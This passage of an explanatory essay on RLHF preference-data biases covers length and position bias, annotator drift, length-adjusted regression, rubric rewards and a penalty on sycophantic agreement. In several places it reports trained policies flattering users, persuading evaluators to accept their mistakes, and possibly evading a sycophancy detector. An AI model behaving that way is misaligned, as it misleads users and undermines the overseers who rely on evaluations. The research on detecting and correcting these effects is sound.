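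Lambert lists several other biases that can pass from preference data into the final model, including verbosity, a liking for certain formatting, and prefix bias, in which the opening of a response influences the choice too much. He considers verbosity and formatting easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to label their pairs and to judge the trained policies, so that labeling and judging would reflect the same preferences. This makes overoptimization easier to study, but it can't reveal a bias that affects both steps, such as favoring superficial features, which they suspected in the experiment with Gemini pairs.

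They propose scoring responses against rubrics, which limit what the judge can reward. A policy trained with rubrics written from the medical prompts alone had a 21.7% win rate, below the 26.8% from a reward model trained on pairs of the policy's own responses. After GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics by comparing excellent responses from several models, the win rate reached 34.4%, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.3004 to 0.3513.

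The independent benchmark makes this result more convincing, but the method requires a rubric for every prompt and a language model to apply it throughout training. The refined version also used 16 responses per prompt from strong models. Rubric scoring can miss a dead link just as easily as a crowdworker can if none of the criteria requires working sources.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that their analysis supports replacing human preferences with explicit rules or oversight by models. This would avoid the annotators' biases only if the rules or models do not share them, and most language models now used as judges have had preference training.

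### Hiding the source and matching lengths

The easiest precaution is to hide which model wrote each response and randomise the order on the screen. Suppose annotators add 0.5 points to whichever response is on the left. If the RL policy's response always appeared there, its win probability in the two-feature example would rise from 75% to 83%. With random positions, it would average 74%. The bias then acts as noise, which makes the labels less informative but doesn't favor either checkpoint.

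Even when annotators don't know which checkpoint wrote each response, the RL policy's responses are still longer, so its win rate remains well above the 62% that quality alone would justify. Wen and colleagues also hid the source, and their evaluators still accepted more of the RL policy's mistakes.

A developer could also pair responses of similar length. In the example, 74% of pairs of RL samples differ in length by less than half a unit, but only about 7% of cross-checkpoint pairs do. Finding 1,000 matched cross-checkpoint pairs would therefore take about 15,000 candidates, which is practical because generating responses takes little compute.

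The bigger problem is that the supervised responses in the matched pairs are unusually long, on average about 1.7 units longer than that model's typical response. Annotators would therefore be comparing the RL policy with the supervised model at its most verbose. Matching also removes most of the evidence about how long people want responses to be.

### Adjusting for length by regression

Instead of discarding pairs, Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect of length from the comparisons they had. They fitted a logistic regression with the identity of each policy and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths as features:

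log-odds(A preferred to B) = θ_A − θ_B + γ log(length of A / length of B).

Here θ_A and θ_B measure the general appeal of the two policies that wrote the responses, and γ measures the effect of length. Setting the logarithm to zero gives the predicted win rate for responses of equal length. In the two-feature example, where length enters directly rather than as a logarithm, the same method would reduce the win rate at the average difference from 75% to 62%.

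The regression needs the policies' response lengths to overlap. If the RL policy always wrote exactly twice as much as its ancestor, the data couldn't separate γ from the difference between the policies. Same-policy pairs help because θ_A and θ_B cancel, so the effect of length in those pairs estimates γ. Cross-checkpoint pairs can then be used to estimate the difference between the policies. The estimate of γ needs to be quite precise, because an error of 0.1 per unit changes the adjusted quality gap in the example by 0.2.

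The method also assumes that length has the same effect for every policy, which is doubtful. In the news evaluation, ratings rose by 1.28 points per 100 extra characters for one RL policy, whose summaries averaged 166 characters, but by only 0.14 for the references, which averaged 314. Extra words probably help a very short summary more than a long one. Because the regression doesn't separate useful length from padding, it also removes credit for the better coverage of longer summaries.

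This adjustment corrects the measured win rate but leaves the reward model unchanged. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction to the reward itself for sycophancy. On prompts with a false belief, it subtracts λ points from every response that agrees, where

λ = β log(m₁/m₀).

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting responses. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, there is no penalty. If all the correcting responses had the same score and every agreeing response scored one point higher, λ would be one point. At the optimum, the penalty keeps the rate of agreement at its level before reinforcement learning and otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible.

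The developer has to identify the prompts that contain false beliefs and the responses that endorse them. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree with false beliefs in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues tested their account of amplification, but not this correction. They note that other researchers have reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty under best-of-N sampling.

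### Annotator drift

Annotator bias can also change during a project. If a developer collects supervised pairs in the first month and RL pairs in the third, annotators may have become stricter or more tired in between, and the change will look like a difference between the two kinds of pair. Bai and colleagues warn that this complicates their results on online training, because their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and they expected its quality to have improved.

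Developers can detect such drift with control comparisons. They repeat the same type of comparison in every batch, as Stiennon and colleagues did with supervised samples and human-written references, and check whether the win rate changes. When the win rate is near 50%, detecting a change of five percentage points at two standard errors takes about 800 control labels per batch, and detecting a change of ten points takes about 200. These labels improve the reward model less than labels on new kinds of pair would.

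Stiennon and colleagues also drew 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool to measure how well annotators agreed. This showed them who needed feedback, but part of the labelling budget went to repeated pairs.

Neither check detects a bias that all annotators had from the start. A control can also miss drift in a feature that barely differs between its two sources. If supervised samples and references are equally polite, their win rate won't show that annotators have started to reward politeness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for changes in annotators' state and treats those changes as a separate source of bias, which a reward model can learn and reinforcement learning can amplify.

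### Separating the annotator from the prompt's author

People who write a prompt containing a mistaken belief are likely to share that belief, so they may choose the response that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic policies when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses. Lambert credits John Schulman with raising a similar question.

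Bai and colleagues had each crowdworker write messages and choose between the replies, while Stiennon and colleagues hired annotators to judge summaries of other people's Reddit posts. Comparing the two projects can't test the conjecture because their tasks are too different. Users who rate a chatbot's answers to their own questions also write the prompts they annotate, which may be one reason their feedback is risky.

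Using a separate annotator is easy for single prompts but difficult for conversations. In Anthropic's project, the chosen reply became part of the conversation, and the crowdworker then wrote the next message. Lambert notes that if the prompt writer can't choose, someone else has to do so in real time before the conversation can continue. A separate annotator may also misunderstand what the prompt writer wanted. And using one only addresses the bias that comes from an annotator sharing the prompt writer's mistake, since an annotator who knows the right answer may still prefer the reply that seems more supportive.
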